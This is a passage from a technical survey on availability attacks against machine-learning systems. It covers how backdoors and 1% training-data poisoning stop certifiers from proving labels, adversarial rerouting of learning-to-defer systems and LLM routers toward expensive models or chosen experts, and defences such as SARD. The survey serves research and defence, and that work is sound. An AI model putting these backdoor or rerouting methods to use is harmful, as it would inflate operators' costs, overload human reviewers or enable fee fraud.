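| B | ALOE | Eight data sets | 8/255 | Both | 0.843 | 0.287 |
| B | ATD | Eight data sets | 8/255 | Both | 0.943 | 0.693 |
| C | ATD | Nine data sets | 8/255 | Both | 0.943 | 0.691 |
| C | RODEO | Nine data sets | 8/255 | Both | 0.932 | 0.695 |
| D | ALOE | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Both | 0.788 | 0.161 |
| D | ATD | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Both | 0.820 | 0.371 |
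| D | RODEO | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Both | 0.756 | 0.378 |
| D | AROS | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | Both | 0.882 | 0.801 |
| E | ACET | CIFAR-100 | 2.6/255 | Novel only | 0.907 | 0.745 |
| E | GOOD, 80% of outliers | CIFAR-100 | 2.6/255 | Novel only | 0.856 | 0.482 |

ATD's score fell from about 0.69 to 0.37 when CIFAR-100 became the only source of novel images. Mirzaei and Mathis attribute the higher published scores for ATD and RODEO to averaging in results on easier data sets, such as handwritten digits. RODEO and ATD scored almost the same in test C, but RODEO did better when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data, scoring 0.647 to ATD's 0.548.

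AROS did much better than the other defences in test D, but it was not the best in every comparison. When the novel data was LSUN, a set of scene photographs, RODEO scored 0.851 under attack and AROS scored 0.824. The paper's results also probably contain a copying error, because the scores for ALOE and ATD on LSUN and a second scene collection are exactly the same with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data as with CIFAR-100.

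Even AROS would make many mistakes at a fixed threshold. Mirzaei and Mathis measured how often it misjudged one kind of image when the threshold was set to get 95% of the other kind right. In test D, the attack raised this error rate from 39% to 45% for AROS and from 43% to 81% for RODEO. Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both kinds of image and chose the threshold afterwards, so their tests do not measure forced abstention directly.

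### How well the attacks suited the defences

A weak attack can make a detector look robust. Gradient attacks are especially likely to fail around novel images, because the network's output can be completely flat there, leaving no gradient to follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that some defences would have looked much stronger without attacks transferred from other models. Even with up to 500 steps and five restarts, they warned that they might have overestimated the robustness of some methods. GOOD's guarantees do not depend on the quality of any attack.

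Chen and colleagues aimed their attack at ALOE's softmax output, which is a suitable target when ALOE is used alone. Combining ALOE with ODIN, which rescales the softmax and alters each image before scoring it, raised the AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.913 to 0.927. The attack they describe does not account for either of ODIN's changes, so an attack that accounted for them might remove the improvement.

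ATD has withstood more varied attacks. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked it with 100 steps, compared with ten for most earlier defences, and found that its AUROC stopped falling after about 50. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, lowered the AUROC only from 0.693 to 0.688, and attacks transferred from seven other detectors left it at 0.865 or higher. The RODEO paper later tested ATD with a 1,000-step attack and reported almost the same result as the original test.

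The results for AROS should be read with more caution. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced its adversarially trained feature network with an ordinary one, it still had an AUROC of 0.567 under attack, whereas the same kind of replacement had reduced ATD to 0.029. The stability layer may protect the features of an ordinary network, but it pulls nearby inputs to the same point, which can also shrink the gradients that an attack uses. AutoAttack, which includes a search that doesn't use gradients, lowered the AUROC of the full version of AROS to 0.789, and an adaptive version lowered it to 0.764. These results make shrunken gradients less likely to be the main explanation, but an attack designed for the stability layer would be a better test.

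These defences have also had little independent checking. Several researchers worked on both ATD and RODEO, and Hossein Mirzaei was the first author of both RODEO and AROS, so the comparisons between the three come from overlapping groups.

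## Attacks that send work to the fallback

The fallback that handles rejected inputs usually performs worse or costs more than the model. An attacker who forces abstentions can therefore damage the system without causing any wrong labels. Certified classifiers are vulnerable because they abstain whenever they cannot prove that a label is stable. Learning-to-defer systems are also vulnerable because they pass some inputs to experts, who may charge for each one.

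### What a high abstention rate costs

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, divide fallbacks into two groups. Some keep the system answering, but less well. Examples are a simpler model, hand-written rules or a constant default. If $u_{\text{model}}$ and $u_{\text{fallback}}$ are the average utilities of the two and $a$ is the abstention rate, the utility of the whole system is

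$$u_{\text{total}}=(1-a)\,u_{\text{model}}+a\,u_{\text{fallback}} .$$

Other fallbacks preserve quality but use more resources, such as a human reviewer or a slower, more precise certifier. The model runs on every input, so the cost of the fallback comes on top:

$$c_{\text{total}}=c_{\text{model}}+a\,c_{\text{fallback}} .$$

Lorenz and colleagues also put doing nothing in the second group, as when a login system refuses access or a self-driving car stops.

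Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a simpler fallback model is right 70% of the time. Raising the abstention rate from 2% to 50% lowers overall accuracy from 94.5% to 82.5%. If the fallback is a person instead, the added time is the bigger problem. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an input. If the model takes 1 unit of time and the person takes 1,000, the same rise in abstentions increases the average time per input from 21 units to 501.

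Both averages are fixed in the utility formula, but forcing a system to reject easy inputs may also lower $u_{\text{model}}$, because the inputs it still answers are harder on average.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

The cost formula assumes that the fallback can expand to meet demand, but a team of reviewers has limited capacity. Suppose a system processes 10,000 items an hour and normally rejects 2% of them, or 200, and its reviewers can handle 300 an hour. The table shows what happens if an attacker alters some of the items for eight hours, assuming that rejected items arrive steadily and reviewers take them in order.

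| Extra rejections per hour | Total per hour | Backlog after 8 hours | Wait for a new item | Time to clear the backlog after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 0 | None | None |
| 100 | 300 | 0 | None | None |
| 150 | 350 | 400 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| 300 | 500 | 1,600 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 16 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 7,200 | 24 hours | 72 hours |

The first 100 forced rejections an hour only use up the reviewers' spare time. Any beyond that create a backlog that grows for as long as the attack lasts. To cause a backlog, the attacker needs to affect just over 1% of the traffic. The 200 items an hour that really need a reviewer wait in the same queue, so the delay also affects people whose items the attacker never touched.

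Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. In this example, that would take about 33 times as many reviewers and remove most of the reason for using a model. They suggest that a proven limit on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain would also help.

### Why a certified classifier has to abstain

The certifiers that Lorenz and colleagues attacked use bounds on the logits, much as GOOD does. They can prove that a label is stable throughout the perturbation budget if the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bound for every other class. For example, if the predicted class has a logit between 4.0 and 6.0 and its closest rival has one between 1.0 and 3.5, the label cannot change. If the rival's upper bound is 4.2 instead, the certifier cannot prove this, but the label may still be stable because the bounds are often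 looser than the true range. Determining exactly whether a label is stable is NP-complete, so exact methods work only on small networks.

Engineers can use a certifier before or after deployment. Offline certification, done before deployment, measures the share of test images that get a certificate. That share predicts later performance only if later inputs come from the same distribution, and an attacker can supply inputs that don't.

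Online certification checks each input as it arrives. If the certifier succeeds, every point within $\varepsilon$ of the received input has the same label. If the attacker changed the original input by no more than $\varepsilon$, the original is one of those points, so the attack cannot have changed the label. If the certifier fails, the original might have had a different label, so the system abstains and passes the input to the fallback.

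An attacker cannot break a sound proof, but can stop the certifier from finding one.

### Backdoors that defeat the proof

Lorenz and colleagues did this with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model learns in training and a particular trigger later activates. Their trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the top left corner of the image. The square can change those pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$, so the certifier's guarantee around the original image doesn't cover the triggered image.

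The backdoored model must keep both its accuracy and its share of certified predictions high on clean images to pass the victim's tests. Only images with the trigger should fail certification.

In the direct attack, the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the victim. The training objective combines three losses:

$$\min_w\ \alpha L_{\text{nat}}+\beta L_{\text{rob}}+\gamma L_{\text{bckd}} .$$

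The first loss rewards accuracy on clean images, and the second rewards wide margins between the certifier's bounds on those images. The third applies to an image $t(x)$ with the trigger added. It uses the lower bound $\underline{o_y}$ for the correct class and the upper bound $\overline{o_i}$ for each other class:

$$L_{\text{bckd}}=\max\Big(0,\ \min_{i\ne y}\big(\underline{o_y}-\overline{o_i}\big)\Big).$$

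If the correct class has a lower bound of 4.0 and the others have upper bounds of 3.5 and 1.0, the loss is 0.5. Training reduces the loss to zero by making the bounds of the correct class and one other class meet or overlap, which makes the proof fail. Cutting the loss off at zero prevents training from pushing the bounds apart indefinitely.

In the indirect attack, the victim trains the model, and the attacker adds a few images to the training data, each with the trigger and a random label. With ten classes, the model's best prediction for such images is to give every label a probability of 1/10, which leaves the certifier no margin between the logits. Lorenz and colleagues added poisoned images equal to 1% of the clean data.

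Both backdoors require the attacker to tamper with training as well as inputs, whereas ACE and the false-novelty attacks need access only to the inputs of a finished model. Lorenz and colleagues argue that access to training is realistic, since companies buy trained models from suppliers and collect training data from the web. In one of their examples, a supplier plants a backdoor in a car's sign-recognition system, and a sticker on a sign then forces the driver to take over. In the other, an attacker poisons public malware data that an app store uses for training. The trigger is a harmless-looking piece of code, and putting it in a popular software library could send many developers' apps to manual review.

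Small perturbations alone could force some certified classifiers to abstain. Suppose the nearest input with a different label is $1.5\varepsilon$ away. The clean input can get a certificate, but if an attacker moves it $\varepsilon$ toward that other input, the two are only $0.5\varepsilon$ apart, and no sound certifier can prove that the label is stable within $\varepsilon$. Lorenz and colleagues did not test this attack. It would not work on inputs far from every boundary, where a backdoor still can.

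### Results on digits and traffic signs

The main tests used MNIST digits and a small fully connected network. The table gives results at $\varepsilon=0.02$, or about 5/255. Provable training trains the network to have tight, well-separated bounds.

| Attack | Training method | Certified, clean images | Certified with trigger, unattacked model | Certified with trigger, attacked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
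| Direct | Chosen by the attacker | 97.1% | 97.2% | 14.6% |
| 1% poisoned data | Ordinary | 86.6% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| 1% poisoned data | Adversarial | 91.5% | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| 1% poisoned data | Provable | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

The direct attack raised the abstention rate on images with the trigger from 2.8% to 85.4%. An attacker who achieved that rate in the review example could start a backlog with 118 submissions an hour. On clean images, the attacked models performed almost the same as unattacked ones, so the victim's usual tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

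Some of these abstentions were on images that the attacked model would have mislabelled. The direct attack lowered the model's accuracy on images with the trigger to 46.9%, averaged over five perturbation budgets. Lorenz and colleagues therefore trained another version with a fourth loss that rewarded accuracy on those images. This version labelled 98.6% of them correctly, but the certifier could prove only 7.8% of the labels at $\varepsilon=0.03$ and none at 0.05. The attack was weak at 0.01, where 95.7% still received certificates.

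Poisoning sometimes caused accepted errors instead of abstentions. With provable training at $\varepsilon=0.05$, the certifier still approved 93.6% of the labels on images with the trigger. Accuracy on such images averaged only 8.8% across the provably trained models, so most of the approved labels were probably wrong. The certifier could approve them because a certificate proves only that a label is stable. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that this training method puts so much weight on stability that the network learned arbitrary but stable labels.

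Adding more poison made little difference above a low level. In a separate test with ordinary training, poison equal to 0.5% of the data reduced the certified share from 88.3% to 8.9%, and 1% reduced it to 3.5%. The figure for 1% in the main test was 15.6%, so results varied between runs. The largest drop from poisoning in the main test was 77 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a drop of up to 95 points for poisoning, but that figure comes from the direct attack with the fourth loss.

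*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, the version of the work published in 2023, reports that 1% poisoning can make a model unavailable for up to 100% of inputs with the trigger. Such a maximum needs to be compared with how often the system abstains without an attack. In the 2021 results at $\varepsilon=0.04$, the poisoned model with ordinary training certified none of those images, but the unattacked model had certified only 20.6%, so the system would have abstained on most of them anyway.

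The traffic-sign tests covered only poisoning and used a convolutional network. The table shows the share of predictions on signs with the trigger that were certified before and after the attack.

| Training method | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.010 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.3% → 13.1% | 19.3% → 3.0% |
| Adversarial | 63.1% → 17.5% | 40.5% → 9.3% |
| Provable | 83.0% → 40.8% | 73.4% → 32.2% |

Even the best unattacked model abstained on more than a quarter of the signs at $\varepsilon=0.010$, which would be far too often for a car that hands control to its driver. A larger network with six convolutional layers got no certificates at that budget, with or without poison. At 0.005, it got certificates for 20% of clean signs and 10% of signs with the trigger, so on networks like this the fallback handles most inputs even without an attack.

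Switching to DeepPoly, another certifier that uses linear bounds, barely changed the MNIST results. Lorenz and colleagues expect similar backdoors to work against other kinds of certifier, including randomized smoothing, but did not test this.

### Defences against the backdoors

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences, all designed for backdoors that cause a chosen wrong label. One of these, fine-pruning, removes the neurons that are least active on clean images and then retrains the network on trusted data. In the model with ordinary training and 1% poisoned training data, removing 75% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer raised the certified share of images with the trigger from 15.6% to 38.0%. The figure for clean images was 90.8%, so the backdoor was weaker but still worked.

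Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that would send every image to the same label. A label that is unusually easy to reach suggests a backdoor. Trojan network detection reconstructs inputs that strongly activate the network and looks for unusually large changes in the logits. Both failed to detect the backdoor, probably because it doesn't favour any particular label. Random labels make the network uncertain about all the classes, and the logits changed by similar amounts.

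None of these tests included a defence designed for this attack. The operator could watch for a sudden rise in abstentions, but that would reveal the attack only after it had begun and would not remove the backdoor.

### Learning to defer

A certified classifier sends every rejected input to the same fallback. A learning-to-defer system can send inputs to several experts, which may be people or other models. A router assigns each input to the main model or one of the experts.

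*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which engineers train the main model and the experts first, then keep them fixed while training the router. The router gives each agent $j$ a score $r(x,j)$ and sends the input $x$ to the agent with the highest score. Agent 0 is the main model, and the rest are experts. The cost of choosing the main model, $c_0$, is its error on that input. The cost of choosing expert $j$, $c_j$, is the expert's error plus a consultation fee $\beta_j$.

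The chosen agent can change abruptly as the scores move, which makes the cost difficult to minimise directly. Router training therefore uses a smoother loss:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j\,\Phi(r,x,j),\qquad \tau_j=\sum_{i\ne j}c_i .$$

Here $\Phi(r,x,j)$ is a classification loss that falls as agent $j$'s score rises relative to the others. Its weight $\tau_j$ is the total cost of the other agents, so training steers the router toward an agent when the others have high costs. For example, if the main model is right, two experts are wrong and there are no fees, the weights are 2 for the model and 1 for each expert.

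### Two attacks on the router

Montreuil and colleagues designed an untargeted attack, which tries to send an input to an unsuitable agent, and a targeted attack, which tries to send it to an agent of the attacker's choice. The untargeted attack looks for the perturbation that maximises the router's training loss:

$$x'=\arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j\,\Phi(r,x',j).$$

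The targeted attack minimises the loss for the chosen agent $j_t$:

$$x'=\arg\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\ \tau_{j_t}\,\Phi(r,x',j_t).$$

To run the untargeted attack, an attacker needs to know every agent's cost, which depends on the right answer. In the targeted attack, $\tau_{j_t}$ is the same for every version of a given input, so the attacker can leave it out and doesn't need the right answer. Sending an input to an expert is a forced abstention if the main model would otherwise have received it and answered correctly. An attacker can also choose the main model as the target, to prevent it from deferring inputs that should go to an expert.

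An attacker may profit from choosing which expert receives a case. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a medical system that pays a specialist for each case. An attacker working with that specialist could alter images so that the router sends the specialist more cases, and the two could share the fees. The specialist might answer every case correctly, so checking accuracy alone would not expose the fraud. The same attack could overload an expert and cause a backlog like the one in the review example.

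This analysis assumes that the perturbation affects the router but not the agents' predictions. That is reasonable if the agent is a doctor who cannot see the change, or if the agents receive an unaltered copy. If the main model receives the altered image, the perturbation could also change its answer.

### How SARD protects the router

Montreuil and colleagues' defence, SARD (Smooth Adversarial Regularized Deferral), trains the router to keep its scores stable under perturbation. For each agent $j$, it replaces $\Phi(r,x,j)$ with

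$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\rho},x,j\right)+\nu\max_{\lVert x'_j-x\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert\Delta_r(x'_j,j)-\Delta_r(x,j)\big\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\Delta_r(x,j)$ lists the gaps between agent $j$'s score and each of the other scores. The first term trains the router to rank the agents correctly on the clean input, with $\rho$ setting the scale of the scores. The second penalises it for letting a perturbation change the gaps, and $\nu$ controls the strength of the penalty. The training objective also includes a regularisation term that discourages large parameters.

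Suppose the main model scores 2.0 and two experts score 0.5 and 0.1, so the main model leads by 1.5 and 1.9. A perturbation changes the scores to 1.2, 1.0 and 0.1, reducing the leads to 0.2 and 1.1. The router still chooses the main model, but SARD penalises the change in the leads, which has size $\sqrt{1.3^2+0.8^2}\approx1.53$. Training can therefore correct a weakness before it becomes large enough to change the routing.

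SARD searches for a separate worst-case perturbation for each agent. A real attacker can apply only one perturbation to each input, so the training objective errs on the side of overstating the danger.

The theoretical guarantee covers a related loss that SARD's loss approximates from above. It is a consistency result, meaning that a router close to the best possible value of that loss is also close to the best possible deferral cost under attack. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the main model's average excess cost over the best available model, and $\epsilon_1$ the router's excess training loss. If the sets of possible models and routers are rich enough, the logarithmic version of the loss gives

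$$\text{excess deferral cost under attack}\ \le\ \epsilon_0+\frac{\epsilon_1}{\log 2}.$$

With $\epsilon_0=0.02$ and $\epsilon_1=0.10$, the excess is at most about 0.16. A preprint of the paper multiplies $\epsilon_1$ by $\log 2$, but the steps of its proof give $\epsilon_1/\log 2$. This correction roughly doubles the second term of the bound and doesn't affect consistency.

For SARD itself, the bound compares SARD's loss with the lowest possible value of the related loss. SARD's loss is always at least as large as the related loss, so the difference may stay above zero even after perfect training. This makes the guarantee weaker for the method engineers would actually use. The guarantee also covers only an average over inputs, so it does not rule out an attack that redirects a particular input.

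### Results for SARD

Montreuil and colleagues used projected gradient descent attacks to compare SARD with earlier routers on three tasks, and averaged the results over four runs. For CIFAR-100, they trained SARD with 40 attack steps and a budget of 8/255. The California Housing task is to predict house prices, and the table gives the root mean square error (lower is better). Pascal VOC is an object-detection task with only two experts, scored by mean average precision (higher is better).

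| Task | Router | No attack | Untargeted | Toward expert 1 | Toward expert 2 | Toward expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | Standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 64.8% |
| California Housing, error | Standard | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| California Housing, error | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
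| Pascal VOC, precision | Standard | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 | 20.4 | – |
| Pascal VOC, precision | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.7 | 39.5 | – |

The CIFAR-100 experts were simulated. Each was right 94% of the time on its own categories and guessed on the others. The first two had overall accuracies of 53.9% and 45.1%, while the third had only 5.8% because it covered just five categories. When the attacker targeted either of the first two, the standard system's accuracy came within a percentage point of that expert's, which suggests that the attack sent nearly every image to the chosen expert.

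SARD largely prevented this but lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.8 percentage points. Under targeted attacks, the system remained slightly more accurate than the main model alone (61.0%). Under the untargeted attack, its accuracy fell to 49.8%, so sending every image to the main model would have been more accurate. That comparison assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the main model's answers.

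SARD did better on the other two tasks, with little or no loss when there was no attack. Each California Housing expert specialised in one part of the state and did badly elsewhere, with errors between 0.91 and 1.85 over the whole data set. The standard system's error under attack was well below that range, so the attacks probably redirected only some of the inputs. The untargeted attack did less damage on this data set than attacks toward the first and third experts. Maximising the router's training loss therefore doesn't always find the most harmful routing, and a stronger untargeted attack might do more damage to SARD too.

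The published results measure answer quality but not how many inputs each expert received. A robust router should reduce overload and fraudulent fees, but measuring either would require counting the redirected inputs. An attack that sends inputs to an accurate expert could be expensive even if the system's accuracy stayed the same or improved.

*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to systems that train the predictor and the routing together, where a perturbation can change both the prediction and the decision to defer. The paper defines attacks for classification and regression and proposes training losses that account for the agents' costs.

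### Routers for language models

Similar attacks work on routers that send easy queries to a cheap language model and difficult queries to an expensive one. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) describes attacks that alter a query so that the router chooses the expensive model. A user might do this to get better answers than the operator intended to pay for, or to increase the operator's costs. The attacks also worked when the attacker could not inspect the target router and used another router to design the alteration.

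*RerouteGuard* (2026) tested three attacks on four routers. Two were especially vulnerable, with success rates close to 90% when the attacker had partial knowledge of the system. The expensive model was GPT-4o, billed per call, and the cheap one ran locally with no per-call charge. Each successful attack therefore made the operator pay for a GPT-4o call on a query that the local model could have answered.

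A cascade runs the cheap model first and passes the query to the expensive one only if it rates the first answer inadequate. The escalation rate, the share of queries it passes on, takes the place of the abstention rate $a$ in Lorenz and colleagues' cost formula. If the models cost 1 and 20 per query, raising the escalation rate from 20% to 90% increases the average cost from 5 to 19. For a router, which runs only the model it chooses, the same change would raise the average from 4.8 to 18.1.

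*When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) attacked cascades by adding eight tokens (short pieces of text) to each query. The attack on the component that decides whether to escalate had to leave the preceding model's answer unchanged, much as ACE preserves a classifier's label. It also had to keep the cascade's final answer wrong, so the operator could pay for the larger model without getting a better result.

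An operator can usually buy computing power faster than it can hire reviewers, so these attacks are more likely to cause high bills than long queues. *Rerouting LLM Routers* suggests looking for users whose queries reach the expensive model unusually often. That could expose an account that sends many altered queries, but an attacker could spread them across several accounts, and the check could also flag honest users who ask difficult questions.

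## Selective classifiers trained to resist forced rejection

SARD trains a router so that a perturbation is less likely to change where an input goes. A selective classifier needs similar protection against forced abstention, but many methods for training selective classifiers against adversarial examples count any abstention on a perturbed input as a success, so the training does not favor answering over abstaining.

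### What robust error with detection leaves out

The usual measure for these methods is robust error with detection. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines it as the share of inputs for which the system fails on the clean version or an attacker can obtain a wrong label:

$$R^{\text{det}}_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\{f(x)\ne y\ \text{ or }\ f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big].$$

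Here $d$ is the distance in the chosen norm, and $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy with detection is one minus this error. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, so a system cannot score well by rejecting everything. But a system could answer every clean input correctly, abstain whenever one is changed even slightly, and still have an error of zero.

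CCAT (confidence-calibrated adversarial training; Stutz and colleagues, 2020) trains a network with softened labels on perturbed images so that a confidence threshold will reject them. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested it on MNIST digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50%. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, an attacker could force a rejection by changing each pixel by no more than 0.02, a twentieth of that limit.

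The vulnerability appears over a narrow range of perturbation sizes. If rejections count as errors only for changes of up to 0.004, CCAT's error is 25.2%, slightly above its 24.5% robust error with detection. Raising the limit to 0.02 increases the error to 99.4%. On CIFAR-10, changes of no more than 0.4/255 per pixel caused a rejection or an accepted misclassification on all 1,000 test images.

### Putting a price on rejection

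Chen and colleagues replace the free rejection with a rejection loss $\ell(r)$, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the cost of rejecting an input after a perturbation of size $r$. They concentrate on losses that never rise with $r$. Their reasoning is that a good classifier should still recognise a slightly altered image, whereas abstaining may be the best available response to a large change. The two versions they use are

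$$\ell_{\text{step}}(r)=\mathbf 1\{r\le\alpha_0\varepsilon\},\qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(r)=\Big(1-\frac r\varepsilon\Big)^t .$$

The step loss applies the full penalty for rejecting an input changed by up to a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the budget, and no penalty for larger changes. The ramp loss decreases gradually to zero at the full budget, and a larger $t$ makes it decrease faster.

A rejection penalty that shrinks as the perturbation grows reflects what one can reasonably expect of a classifier, but not the resources most fallbacks use. A human reviewer spends about as long on a heavily altered image as on a slightly altered one.

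The total robust loss lets the attacker choose whichever failure costs the system more. An accepted error costs 1, and a rejection costs $\ell(r)$:

$$L_\varepsilon(f;\ell)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\max\big(\mathbf 1\{f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\},\ \mathbf 1\{f(x')=\bot\}\,\ell(d(x,x'))\big)\Big].$$

Because an operator may not know the right penalty for rejections when training the system, Chen and colleagues also measure robustness without choosing one. For each $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, let $R_\varepsilon(f,\alpha)$ be the share of inputs for which an attacker can cause either a rejection within $\alpha\varepsilon$ or a wrong label within $\varepsilon$. The robustness curve plots $1-R_\varepsilon(f,\alpha)$ against $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$, the only rejections that count are those of clean inputs, so $R_\varepsilon(f,0)$ is the robust error with detection. At $\alpha=1$,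 every rejection within the budget counts as an error. A classifier without a reject option has a flat curve.

The curve contains enough information to calculate the total robust loss for both kinds of price. For the step loss, the total is simply $R_\varepsilon(f,\alpha_0)$. For the ramp loss with $t\ge1$, it is a weighted average of the error:

$$L_\varepsilon=t\int_0^1(1-\alpha)^{t-1}R_\varepsilon(f,\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

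Suppose a system has an error of 0.2 when only rejections of changes within half the budget count as errors, and 0.6 when rejections of larger changes count too. A step loss with $\alpha_0=0.25$ gives a total of 0.2, and one with $\alpha_0=0.75$ gives 0.6. The ramp loss gives 0.40 for $t=1$, 0.30 for $t=2$ and 0.225 for $t=4$. The same system can therefore look good or bad depending on how quickly the loss for rejecting an input falls as the change to it grows.

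### Rejecting inputs near the boundary

An accepted error is harder to cause if the system rejects every input close to the boundary between classes, because the attacker then has to push an input across the whole rejected region. Chen and colleagues' main theorem calculates what this costs in forced abstentions. Take any classifier $f^*$ without a reject option, and build a selective classifier $f_b$ that abstains whenever an input is within $b\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary of $f^*$. Then for every $\alpha$,

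$$R_\varepsilon(f_b,\alpha)\le R_{\varepsilon'}(f^*),\qquad \varepsilon'=\max\{(\alpha+b)\varepsilon,\ (1-b)\varepsilon\},$$

where $R_{\varepsilon'}(f^*)$ is the ordinary robust error of $f^*$, the share of inputs that an attacker can get it to mislabel within $\varepsilon'$.

The proof shows that whenever $f_b$ fails on an input, $f^*$ also fails within $\varepsilon'$:

1. Suppose $f_b$ rejects some $x'$ within $\alpha\varepsilon$ of the clean input. There is then a point within $b\varepsilon$ of $x'$ to which $f^*$ gives a different label. At least one of the two labels is wrong, and both points are within $(\alpha+b)\varepsilon$ of the clean input.
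2. Suppose instead that $f_b$ accepts some $x''$ within $\varepsilon$ and gives it a wrong label. Because $f_b$ accepted it, $f^*$ gives the same wrong label to every point within $b\varepsilon$ of $x''$. Moving from $x''$ back toward the clean input by a fraction $b$ of the distance reaches one of those points, and that point is within $(1-b)\varepsilon$ of the clean input.

If $f_b$ returns a wrong label within $\alpha\varepsilon$, the argument in step 2 applies. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but neither step depends on the number of classes.

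For example, suppose $f^*$ labels every clean input correctly, every input is farther than $3\varepsilon/4$ from the boundary, and the rejection band is $\varepsilon/4$ wide on each side. With $b=1/4$ and $\alpha=1/2$, both terms in $\varepsilon'$ equal $3\varepsilon/4$, so $R_\varepsilon(f_b,1/2)=0$. This means that no attack within the budget can cause an accepted error, and none within half the budget can force a rejection. With a budget of 8/255, the band is 2/255 wide on each side and every input is farther than 6/255 from the boundary. The table shows the worst an attacker can do by moving an input straight toward the boundary, with losses calculated using a ramp with $t=1$.

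| Distance from boundary | Output without a reject option | Output with the band | Loss without | Loss with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/255 | Wrong once the change exceeds 7/255 | ⊥ from 5/255 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 9/255 | Always right | ⊥ from 7/255 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 11/255 | Always right | Always right | 0 | 0 |

For the input at 7/255, the band turns a possible accepted error into a forced abstention. But it also exposes the input at 9/255, which no attack within the budget could affect before, to forced abstention. The reject option therefore helps most when many inputs lie just within the budget's reach and few lie just outside it.

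A wider band gives more protection against wrong labels and less against forced abstention. For a given $\alpha$, the bound is lowest when $b=(1-\alpha)/2$, which gives $\varepsilon'=(1+\alpha)\varepsilon/2$. If the classifier may reject any perturbed input without penalty ($\alpha=0$), the best band is half the budget wide, and $f^*$ needs to be robust only at $\varepsilon/2$. If no rejection within the budget is acceptable ($\alpha=1$), the best width is zero, so the reject option offers no protection. This last result holds for any construction, because when a rejection counts the same as a wrong label, replacing ⊥ with any label cannot increase the error.

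Chen and colleagues also say that their bound is tight. The probabilities in their printed example add up to less than 1, so a point is missing. The obvious correction gives two nearby inputs with opposite labels, which no classifier can handle. The corrected example shows that the two sides of the bound can be equal, but not that every selective classifier has to give up robustness at large $\alpha$ to gain it at small $\alpha$.

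### Robust detection implies robust classification

Tramèr proved that a selective classifier with low robust error with detection already contains the information needed to answer many of the perturbed inputs it rejects. If its robust error with detection is $\beta$ at budget $\varepsilon$, then someone can build a classifier without a reject option whose robust error is at most $\beta$ at $\varepsilon/2$. The new classifier handles a possibly perturbed input $\hat x$ as follows:

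1. Run the selective classifier on $\hat x$. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it abstains, search every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives there.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

Suppose the selective classifier is robust on the clean input $x$, and the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search in step 2 must succeed, because $x$ itself is within range and the selective classifier accepts it. Any other point the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ from $x$. The selective classifier never returns a wrong label within that distance, so the answer is right. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

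This search has to solve a non-convex optimisation problem for each rejected input, which is intractable for a deep network. If it were tractable, an operator could use it as a fallback and recover the right answer after many forced abstentions. A slow approximate version would give an attacker another way to waste the system's resources, by repeatedly forcing it to run the search.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a selective classifier robust with detection at $\varepsilon$ if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/2$. Chen and colleagues' theorem gives this result when $\alpha=0$ and $b=1/2$. These values give no protection against forced abstention, because a tiny perturbation can move an input that is just over $\varepsilon/2$ from the boundary into the rejection band.

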